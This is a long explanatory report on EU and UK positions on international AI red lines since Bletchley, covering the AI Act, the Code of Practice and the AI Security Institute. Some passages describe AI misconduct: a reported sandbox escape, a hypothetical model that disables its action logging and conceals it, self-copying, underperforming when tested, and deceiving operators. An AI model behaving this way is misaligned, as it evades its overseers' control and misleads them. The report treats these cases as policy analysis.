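# European Union and United Kingdom positions on international AI red lines since the Bletchley summit

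## What an AI red line is and who speaks for the EU and the UK

An AI red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may do with them, that nobody may cross regardless of the expected benefit. Governments have discussed such limits at international meetings since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union (27 member states with a common AI law) and the UK (which left the EU in 2020) have both been active in those talks, mostly with different aims.

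*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of a red line to the arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which all rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable in themselves and should be prohibited rather than managed. In most technology regulation, by contrast, a regulator weighs harm against benefit, asks for safeguards, and allows the product if the safeguards are good enough.

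### Four kinds of limit

Politicians and journalists use "red line" loosely, so it helps to ask which of four things a speaker has in mind:

- A *use ban* prohibits applying AI to a given purpose, whatever model does the work. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, for example.
- A *capability limit* prohibits building or releasing a model that can do a given thing, or that behaves in a given way.
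- A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers a duty, such as stronger safeguards or a meeting of states. It is not itself a ban.
- A *duty to test* obliges a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to let someone else do it.

A language model is a large file of numbers (its weights) plus the software that runs it. To copy itself to outside servers, a model would have to reach that file, get hold of computers elsewhere, move the file there and start it running. The worry is that the developer couldn't switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

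Under a use ban, a person who told an AI model to spread itself across other people's computers would break the law, but the company that built and sold the model would not. If the model copied itself during another task without being asked to, there would be no user to prosecute.

A capability limit would keep a model with a dangerous ability off the market or, in its strictest form, forbid anyone to build it. Developers would have to show before release that their models lack the ability. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site (though not an OECD position), concedes that developers of many current language models probably cannot do this, because the models' inner workings are opaque and people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. The essay argues for building AI differently as a result, but a government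 that wants today's products on sale could equally use the problem as a reason to reject the limit.

Red lines also differ in whether they limit what a model can do or what it does. Moving files and renting servers are ordinary skills for a coding agent, so a limit on the ability to self-copy would probably prohibit many useful products. A limit on the behaviour would allow those products, provided the developer could prove that they never copy themselves without permission.

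With a capability threshold, the release can go ahead once the developer has met the conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defining a threshold as a level of ability which signals that risk has risen and that safeguards must rise with it. For the self-copying model, this might mean tighter security around the weights, closer monitoring, and a warning to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such company promises "if-then commitments". The difference from a red line narrows when the promised response is to stop work. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt development of models with critical cyber-attack abilities, but the halt can end once the company has specified adequate safeguards, whereas no safeguards would lift a red line.

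A duty to test requires less. The developer or an outside evaluator might put the model in a sealed environment with a dummy set of weights and a spare server within reach, and record how many steps of self-replication it completes. Running the test fulfils the duty whatever the result, so a separate rule is needed for what happens after a bad one. The tests also carry risks. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reaching another company's systems is uncomfortably close to installing a copy there, though not the same. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September 2026 that AI which escapes its testing environment is "too powerful", which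 is a rudimentary capability limit.

Self-copying is one of the easier cases to define because it involves actions that a tester can identify. The essay on the OECD site contrasts it with "power-seeking", where it is hard to say whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a user's task counts. But precision has drawbacks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work, and even supporters saw difficulties in applying them. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. Another difficulty was that "self-improvement" could cover routine software optimisation.

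### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to get governments to agree on such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched on 22 September 2025 during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly in New York. Two non-profits manage it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) names a third co-leader, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded. Armangau reports in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the Call at its launch. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 people and 90 organisations as supporters.

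The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are in operation and robustly enforced. The organisers' own next steps are much more modest. By the same date they hoped to see either the start of a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement in which willing states would open talks on a binding treaty. Neither would prohibit anything by itself. On 24 November 2026, with five weeks left, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported an appeal whose timetable ran well past the deadline.

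The organisers do not endorse any particular red line. They offer ten examples, six under "uses" and four under "behaviours". The uses are:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI
- lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes itself off as human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children
- mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts

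These are mostly bans on uses, but the persuasion example also depends on what a system can do, and the one on children adds a compulsory assessment before release, which is closer to a duty to test.

The four examples under "behaviours" are capability limits. The first would forbid deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and another would forbid developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately when human control fails. A third covers cyber-attack agents, but only their "uncontrolled" release, so a developer who restricted access might comply. The fourth, the self-copying case, would forbid developing or deploying systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers credit it to a consensus of senior Chinese and US scientists, and a group of that kind had published the International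 Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) eighteen months before the launch. The wording covers both copying, which a tester can probably define, and self-improvement, which the interviewed researchers found very hard to define.

The campaign has since shifted its focus towards capabilities. Its organisers report that six subjects came up at every one of their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Mass surveillance is not on that list, as the *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* study points out, although it is among the ten examples. The study also finds that existing national rules fit poorly with an international debate about capabilities, so negotiators would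 have little practice to draw on where the potential harm is greatest. Representatives from the EU and the UK attended some of the workshops, one of which took place in London, but their attendance does not imply endorsement.

Several European politicians endorsed the Call as individuals, but their signatures cannot commit the EU or the UK to anything. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, sit in the European Parliament. Both worked on the AI Act, which Benifei helped steer through the Parliament as co-rapporteur. Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Anna Ascani, a vice-president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies, also signed. Signatories from the UK's House of Lords include Tim Clement-Jones, a party spokesman on science and technology, and Beeban Kidron, who sits with no party.

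### Who can commit the EU

The EU has no single government. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws and usually negotiates with outsiders. The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the member states. Voters elect the European Parliament directly. (Two similar names cause endless confusion. The European Council is the gathering of the member states' leaders, who set the EU's general direction. The Council of Europe is not an EU body at all but a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states, the UK among them.)

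According to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*, the Council gives the negotiator of a binding treaty a mandate, authorises the signature and takes the final decision, mostly by qualified majority. A qualified majority is at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires the Parliament's consent for several types of treaty, including those that set up institutions for cooperation or have large budgetary effects. Once the EU has concluded a treaty, it binds the EU's institutions and the member states.

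The EU has already completed this process once for AI, with the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed it that day. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of the EU took the final decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

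The ministers held in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the EU, not its individual member states, should become a party to the convention, because the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act. They also told the Commission to take no position on AI for national security when the parties to the convention meet, since national security remains each member state's responsibility. They want the division of powers between the EU and its member states reassessed for any later AI treaty, so a treaty on red lines would probably begin with an argument inside the EU about who may sign it.

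Non-binding texts also need the Council's approval. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding addendum with Switzerland, on payments for Croatia, without that approval. The judges held that signing such a text is itself an act of policy-making, even when the content matches existing policy. The Council's lawyers, who had just won the case, read the ruling broadly. They concluded in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016) that it covers every non-binding text whose content involves the EU, whichever institution's name is on it.

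In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which covers testing and capability thresholds but contains no ban. On the lawyers' reading, her signature could commit the EU only if the Council had authorised it. Leaders from eight of the 27 member states also signed, and they could commit only their own governments.

Foreign and defence policy is harder still, because the Council must act unanimously, with a few exceptions, and each member state has a veto. Unanimity is required because the member states regard the subject as sensitive (Council of the EU, *Unanimity*). Abstaining does not block a decision, and a government that abstains with a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, though it accepts that the EU as a whole is bound. But the decision fails if the governments making such declarations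 represent a third of the member states and a third of the population. The treaties let the Council use majority voting for some foreign-policy decisions, though never for those with military or defence implications. Members of the Parliament have no active role in agreements that are purely foreign policy, only a right to information at every stage (Mańko, 2024). The veto is unlikely to go soon. Abolishing it by treaty change would require the agreement of every member state, and the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) observed in May that no leading European leader dared to propose it.

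The level of agreement the EU needs depends on how negotiators frame a red line. If they wrote the limit on AI systems copying themselves as a rule about products on the European market, a qualified majority of member states might well be enough. If they framed it as arms control, all 27 governments would have to agree, or at least not object.

A speech by one MEP is that member's opinion. A Parliament resolution is the Parliament's position, but ministers may ignore it. A member state such as France or Germany speaks only for itself on autonomous weapons unless the Council has agreed a common position.

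### Who speaks for the UK

In the UK, ministers make foreign policy and sign treaties without needing a vote beforehand. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). His statement was therefore government policy as soon as he made it.

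Before ratifying a treaty, ministers must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. Parliament must also pass any change in domestic law that the treaty requires. Most international AI texts have been non-binding declarations, which need neither step. Backbench MPs and peers can press ministers to support red lines, but they cannot endorse them on the government's behalf.

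The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an independent regulator. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models and publish research on what they find. They answer to ministers, who decide whether a worrying result should lead to a ban, a new duty or no action.

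## Why the AI Act bans uses but not model capabilities, 2021–2025

Most of the EU's red lines are in the AI Act. Article 5 lists prohibited uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots and coding agents, but it does not list prohibited capabilities. It requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can take a model off the market.

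### The eight prohibited practices

The text that the Council of the EU approved in May 2024 prohibits eight practices. (A ninth ban, on tools that generate non-consensual sexual images, followed in 2026.) The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Seven of the eight bans bind sellers and suppliers as well as users:

- A system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. Several conditions must hold together. The technique has to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Nobody need have intended the harm. Lawful advertising stays lawful.
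- A system may not exploit weaknesses that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Here too the system must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm.
- Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A bank that checks a borrower's repayment history would probably be fine.
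- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.
- Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
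- A system may not sort individuals by their biometric data (a face or a fingerprint, for example) to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of images falls outside the ban, and so does some sorting of biometric data by the police.

The eighth ban, on live facial recognition by the police, has by far the most exceptions. The Act's term is "real-time remote biometric identification": a system compares people in a public place with a database as they pass, without their involvement. Police may not use it in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

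- finding missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing such searches, which it is free not to do. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if authorisation is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and they cannot take a decision that harms someone based on a match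 alone.

The ban is also narrow. It covers the use of live facial recognition but not its sale, so a company can still supply the technology to the police. It does not apply to shops or stadiums, which data protection law governs instead. It also does not apply to police searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as "high-risk", meaning legal but subject to extra safeguards.

A red line holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it, and few of the Act's eight bans meet that standard. The Act's preamble justifies the police exceptions by a public interest "the importance of which outweighs the risks", which is cost-benefit reasoning. The bans on manipulation and social scoring depend on how bad the consequences are. Only the ban on indiscriminate face-scraping has no conditions or exceptions.

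The bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, and the penalties followed six months later. A company that breaks one of them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The meaning of phrases like "significant harm" will therefore stay fairly open until the Court has ruled on some disputes.

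### How four bans became eight

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned four uses of AI: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of weaknesses due to age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police, the last with three exceptions much like those in the final Act. The member states agreed their own position in December 2022, which extended the social-scoring ban to private companies and widened the exploitation ban to protect people in a weak social or economic situation.

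The European Parliament went much further in its position of 14 June 2023, which removed every exception to the ban on live facial recognition. It added bans on face-scraping, predictive policing, biometric sorting by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. It would also have banned searches of recorded footage, unless a court authorised them in a case of serious crime.

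Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law included all four of the Parliament's new bans, most of them in a weaker form. The ban on emotion recognition no longer covered police and border guards, and the ban on predictive policing now covered only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. The law also restored the exceptions for live facial recognition, but with tighter conditions. The 2021 draft had allowed searches for suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the final text raised this threshold to four.

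These arguments were about surveillance, policing and manipulation, and the preamble justifies the bans as protecting dignity, equality, privacy and the rights of the child. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue at the end of 2022, the Commission's proposal was 19 months old and contained almost nothing about them. The Parliament responded by proposing duties for developers. No institution's negotiating position included a ban on a model capability, so the EU never voted one down.

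### Duties for the most capable models

The Act puts the strictest duties on what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so it could not serve as a fixed limit on what a model may do.

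Since capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in several sizes, each trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. One version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Training it took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the Act's threshold of 10^25. The version with 70 billion parameters took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fell below the threshold.

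A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as those above it, and can also change the threshold. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models want the threshold changed. In a statement introducing the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the code for about 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models may cross the current threshold within a few years. They suggest considering capabilities as well as computing power.

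Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack. Developers who publish their models' weights are not exempt.

The preamble gives examples of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; interference with critical infrastructure; disinformation; and problems of control, where a model does not act as humans intend. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. EU law thus treats self-copying models as a risk for developers to assess and reduce, and Article 55 does not prohibit building or selling them.

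### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is brief, and the details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof, while other developers must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

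Before it releases a model, a signatory has to work through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each one by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
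4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The third step is deciding whether the model goes on sale, and the Code leaves much of this to the developer. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For cyber-attack, a company might set one tier at writing an attack on a known software flaw and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It then describes the safeguards each tier requires and justifies what risk it considers acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do and safeguards can fail.

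If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not continue developing or selling the model. The Code mentions withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model, and restricting access to it. This is a kind of capability limit, but each company sets its own. One developer could release a model while another withheld an equally dangerous one, and neither would breach the Code if both could justify their criteria. The limit is also conditional, because better safeguards can make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

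Companies had already been working this way. An index by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the Code's rule on whether to proceed alongside the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Code's main addition is that signatories must show their reasoning to a regulator. The AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted framework and, before a model's release, a report with test results, sample outputs and a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable. The Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

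This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a company with billions invested in a model judges whether the model is too dangerous to sell. But the developer knows the model best and can revise its criteria much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office can recognise a weak justification. The chairs doubted that the office had enough staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and cited the UK's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as better at recruiting technical experts.

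### The power to withdraw a model

If a developer gets the decision wrong, the Commission can step in. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out its powers, roughly in this order:

1. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
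4. It can open talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
5. It can require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access or ignores one of these measures faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

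A withdrawal order works much like a ban on the model concerned. The Commission could issue one because of what the model can do, even if no user has broken the law. This supports a reasonable argument that the EU does limit capabilities, one case at a time.

Still, an order of this kind differs from a red line in three ways. It comes late, because the developer needs no permission to release the model and the Commission must first build a case. It binds only one developer, so a rival with an equally capable model can continue until the Commission acts against it too. And the developer can usually close the case by promising adequate safeguards.

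An order may also fail to remove the danger. It applies to the EU market, so the model can keep running elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that nobody can recall. The preamble partly acknowledges this problem, noting that compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open release and that developers should contact the AI Office early.

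The penalties are also heavier for banned uses. A company can be fined up to 7% of its turnover for using AI to read its employees' emotions, but only up to 3% for refusing to withdraw a dangerous model.

### The same model under both sets of rules

Suppose a US company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU. A town council uses the model to score families on two years of their social media posts and parking fines, then puts those with low scores at the bottom of the list for nursery places.

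The council is breaking Article 5 because it is scoring people on their social behaviour over time and treating some of them badly in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. National authorities enforce the ban, although each member state decides how far it fines public bodies. If a contractor built the ranking system and sold it to the council, the contractor has also broken the law and could face the full 7% fine. The US company has not broken the law as long as it sold a general-purpose model and not a scoring product, and its model stays on sale. The model's capability makes no difference, since a much weaker one could have produced the same ranking.

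Suppose the company's own testers also discover that, during a long task, the model switches off the software that records its actions and then conceals this. The model can evade its developer's control at least some of the time.

Nobody has broken a prohibition this time. The company must assess and reduce the risk, and if it has signed the Code, loss of control is one of the four risks it has to consider. Its next step depends on the risk tiers it defined beforehand. If it defined evading monitoring as unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model until better safeguards are in place. If it set a higher threshold, such as a model that can keep itself running on outside servers for a month, it can leave the model on sale and explain why in an updated report. It may not have to file an incident report, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, damage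 to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and nobody was harmed in this test.

The AI Office might disagree with the updated report. The Commission could then evaluate the model and, if the evaluation confirmed its concerns, order the company to withdraw it. That would take a while, and customers could keep using the model in the meantime.

The position is less clear if the company finds the problem before release. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But according to the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even when a company uses them only internally. A lawyer could probably argue either side for a model that the company never sells but uses to write its code.

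### Reasons for the split, and how well they hold up

The Act grew out of product-safety law, which regulates products according to their intended purpose. A toy, for example, has to be safe for children to play with. The 2021 proposal applied the same method to AI, setting stricter rules for riskier purposes and banning a few. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so it did not fit this scheme, and the negotiators had to add a chapter for it.

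EU law does ban some products regardless of their intended use, such as asbestos fibres. Defenders of the Act's design can answer that asbestos is dangerous in nearly every use, while the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it commercially valuable. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker or a defender. This argument is strong for broad skills like coding but weaker for narrow ones, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, where the legitimate demand must be tiny. Even for narrow abilities, the Code recognises that developers find it technically harder to remove a dangerous biological ability while keeping useful biomedical knowledge.

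A second reason is that lawmakers did not know how to define or measure a dangerous capability. According to the preamble, the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, and computing power is an approximation of them. A law banning an ability would also have to deal with the difficulty of proving that a model lacks it. This is harder if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does worse, which the Code includes in its definition of deception.

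But the Code also requires every signatory to set measurable tiers and base its release decisions on them, which raises the question of why legislators could not do the same. One answer is that a company can rewrite a badly drawn tier in weeks, whereas a statutory limit has to survive in court. This is only a partial answer, because the Act already lets the Commission update the computing threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, and vagueness did not stop the EU from banning techniques that "appreciably" impair a decision. The difficulty of measuring capabilities is a good explanation for why nobody wrote a list of banned capabilities in 2023, but a weaker one for why the Code, two years later, set no common minimum for what counts as unacceptable.

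Opposition from France, Germany and Italy also played a part. In November 2023, with a deal apparently close, the three governments came out against binding rules for foundation models, the negotiators' term at the time for general-purpose models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself. France and Germany also wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, young developers that hoped to compete with American companies.

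The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population between them. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, so they needed one more ally to stop the law. They did not get what they asked for, because the December deal kept binding duties and fines for general-purpose models. The deal kept the codes as a way to comply with those duties, which is why the Code of Practice became so important.

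The three governments opposed duties to test and document models. No capability limit was under negotiation, so their resistance does not explain why the Act lacks one, but it does suggest what the Council would have accepted. If governments with that much weight objected to compulsory testing, a proposal to ban certain models would have had very little chance of passing.

The remaining explanation is the limits of EU competence, meaning the subjects on which the member states have given the EU power to legislate. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, bases the law on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 covers personal data and supports the rules on police use of biometrics. Article 114 covers the internal market and supports most of the rest. Vanhoonacker, Christiansen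 and Lucenti (2026), in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, describe a wider habit behind this choice. The EU has traditionally governed technologies for their economic and social effects, and has paid more attention to their effects on security only since the early 2020s. A limit on models that could help build weapons or escape control looks much like security policy, where the member states guard their powers closely.

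Article 114 can support a complete ban on a product. In *Swedish Match* (2004), the Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on selling oral tobacco, which rested on the same article under an earlier number. Most of Article 5 of the AI Act also rests on Article 114. The EU could very likely ban the sale of models with a given ability if it could show that the ban helped the internal market work, for instance by preventing differing national bans.

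A ban on building dangerous models would be harder for the EU to impose. Article 114 is a poor basis for regulating a laboratory that sells nothing, and member states keep control of their military research. Most frontier developers also train their models outside the EU, chiefly in the United States and China. The EU can shut their products out of its market, but to stop them from building a dangerous model, it needs the agreement of the governments where they work.

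## Bletchley, Seoul and the UK's choice of testing, 2023–2024

In the autumn of 2023, as EU negotiators argued over the last points of the AI Act, the UK had no AI law and did not plan to write one soon. Its white paper of March 2023 had set out five principles and asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, to apply them in their fields. Over the following months, ministers grew more worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models then available. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, conceding to the House of Lords that the emphasis had shifted and that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety.

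### Why the UK called a summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave his reasons a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and noted that some experts thought it would never happen.

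Rishi Sunak had two main complaints about how the world was handling the risks of AI. The only people testing the models were the companies that built them, which he called "marking their own homework", and those companies were competing to build the best models quickest. Governments also had no shared understanding of the dangers, and he thought they could not work together without one. He therefore wanted a first international statement on the risks and a scientific panel inspired by the one on climate change. He invited China to the summit, despite some opposition, because he thought no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

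Sunak was also open about a commercial motive. He expected a country that led on AI safety to attract more of the jobs and investment.

### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The 28 countries included the United States, China and six EU member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). Under a note at the end, "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their powers, so the EU endorsed the declaration only within its own competences.

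The Bletchley Declaration identified two risks from frontier models: people might misuse them, and "issues of control" might arise if the models did not act as humans intend. The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models amplifying disinformation. They agreed that the most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and that nobody fully understood those capabilities.

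They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies in response, which could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration prohibits nothing, sets no capability threshold that would trigger a response, and creates no duties. Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the signatories only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The governments themselves resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and each decides what is appropriate.

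This vagueness was probably necessary to get both Washington and Beijing to sign. Getting both to acknowledge loss of control as a real category of risk was still useful, since a government that denies a danger will not negotiate limits on it. But signing did not require any government to give anything up.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several stricter ideas that participants put off to later summits. Some wanted to turn companies' voluntary promises into law in due course. Others wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, or government tests early in a model's training. The most far-reaching suggestion was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. This presumption could apply to all current models or only to those above a capability threshold,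 and it would create "gates" that a model had to pass before deployment.

A gate of this kind is much closer to a capability limit than anything in the declaration. It would also shift the burden of proof to the developer. Governments usually have to show that a model is dangerous before they can intervene, but under a gate, a model could be kept off the market because its developer didn't understand it.

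### The testing agreement and the new institute

A smaller group made a separate agreement on 2 November. The group consisted of ten countries (the UK, the US, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), the EU, and leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. China was absent. Camrose later confirmed to the Lords that no Chinese company had signed up to the UK's testing arrangements.

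According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should look for abilities that threaten national security, public safety or wider society. The governments planned to fund this work, develop shared methods and, where safe, share the results with other countries where companies would release the model.

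The UK government's summary of the summit describes this as an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The agreement itself is looser. It does not require companies to hand over models, or specify how long before release testers should get them or what happens if the results are bad.

The UK launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit, building it out of an existing government taskforce. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the world from rapid or unexpected advances in AI. Its three jobs were testing advanced models, doing safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. Camrose put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade.

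The institute planned to test models in four areas:

- abilities that help people do harm, such as assistance with cyber-crime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, discrimination and damage to trust in institutions
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, which covers deceiving human operators, replicating without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene

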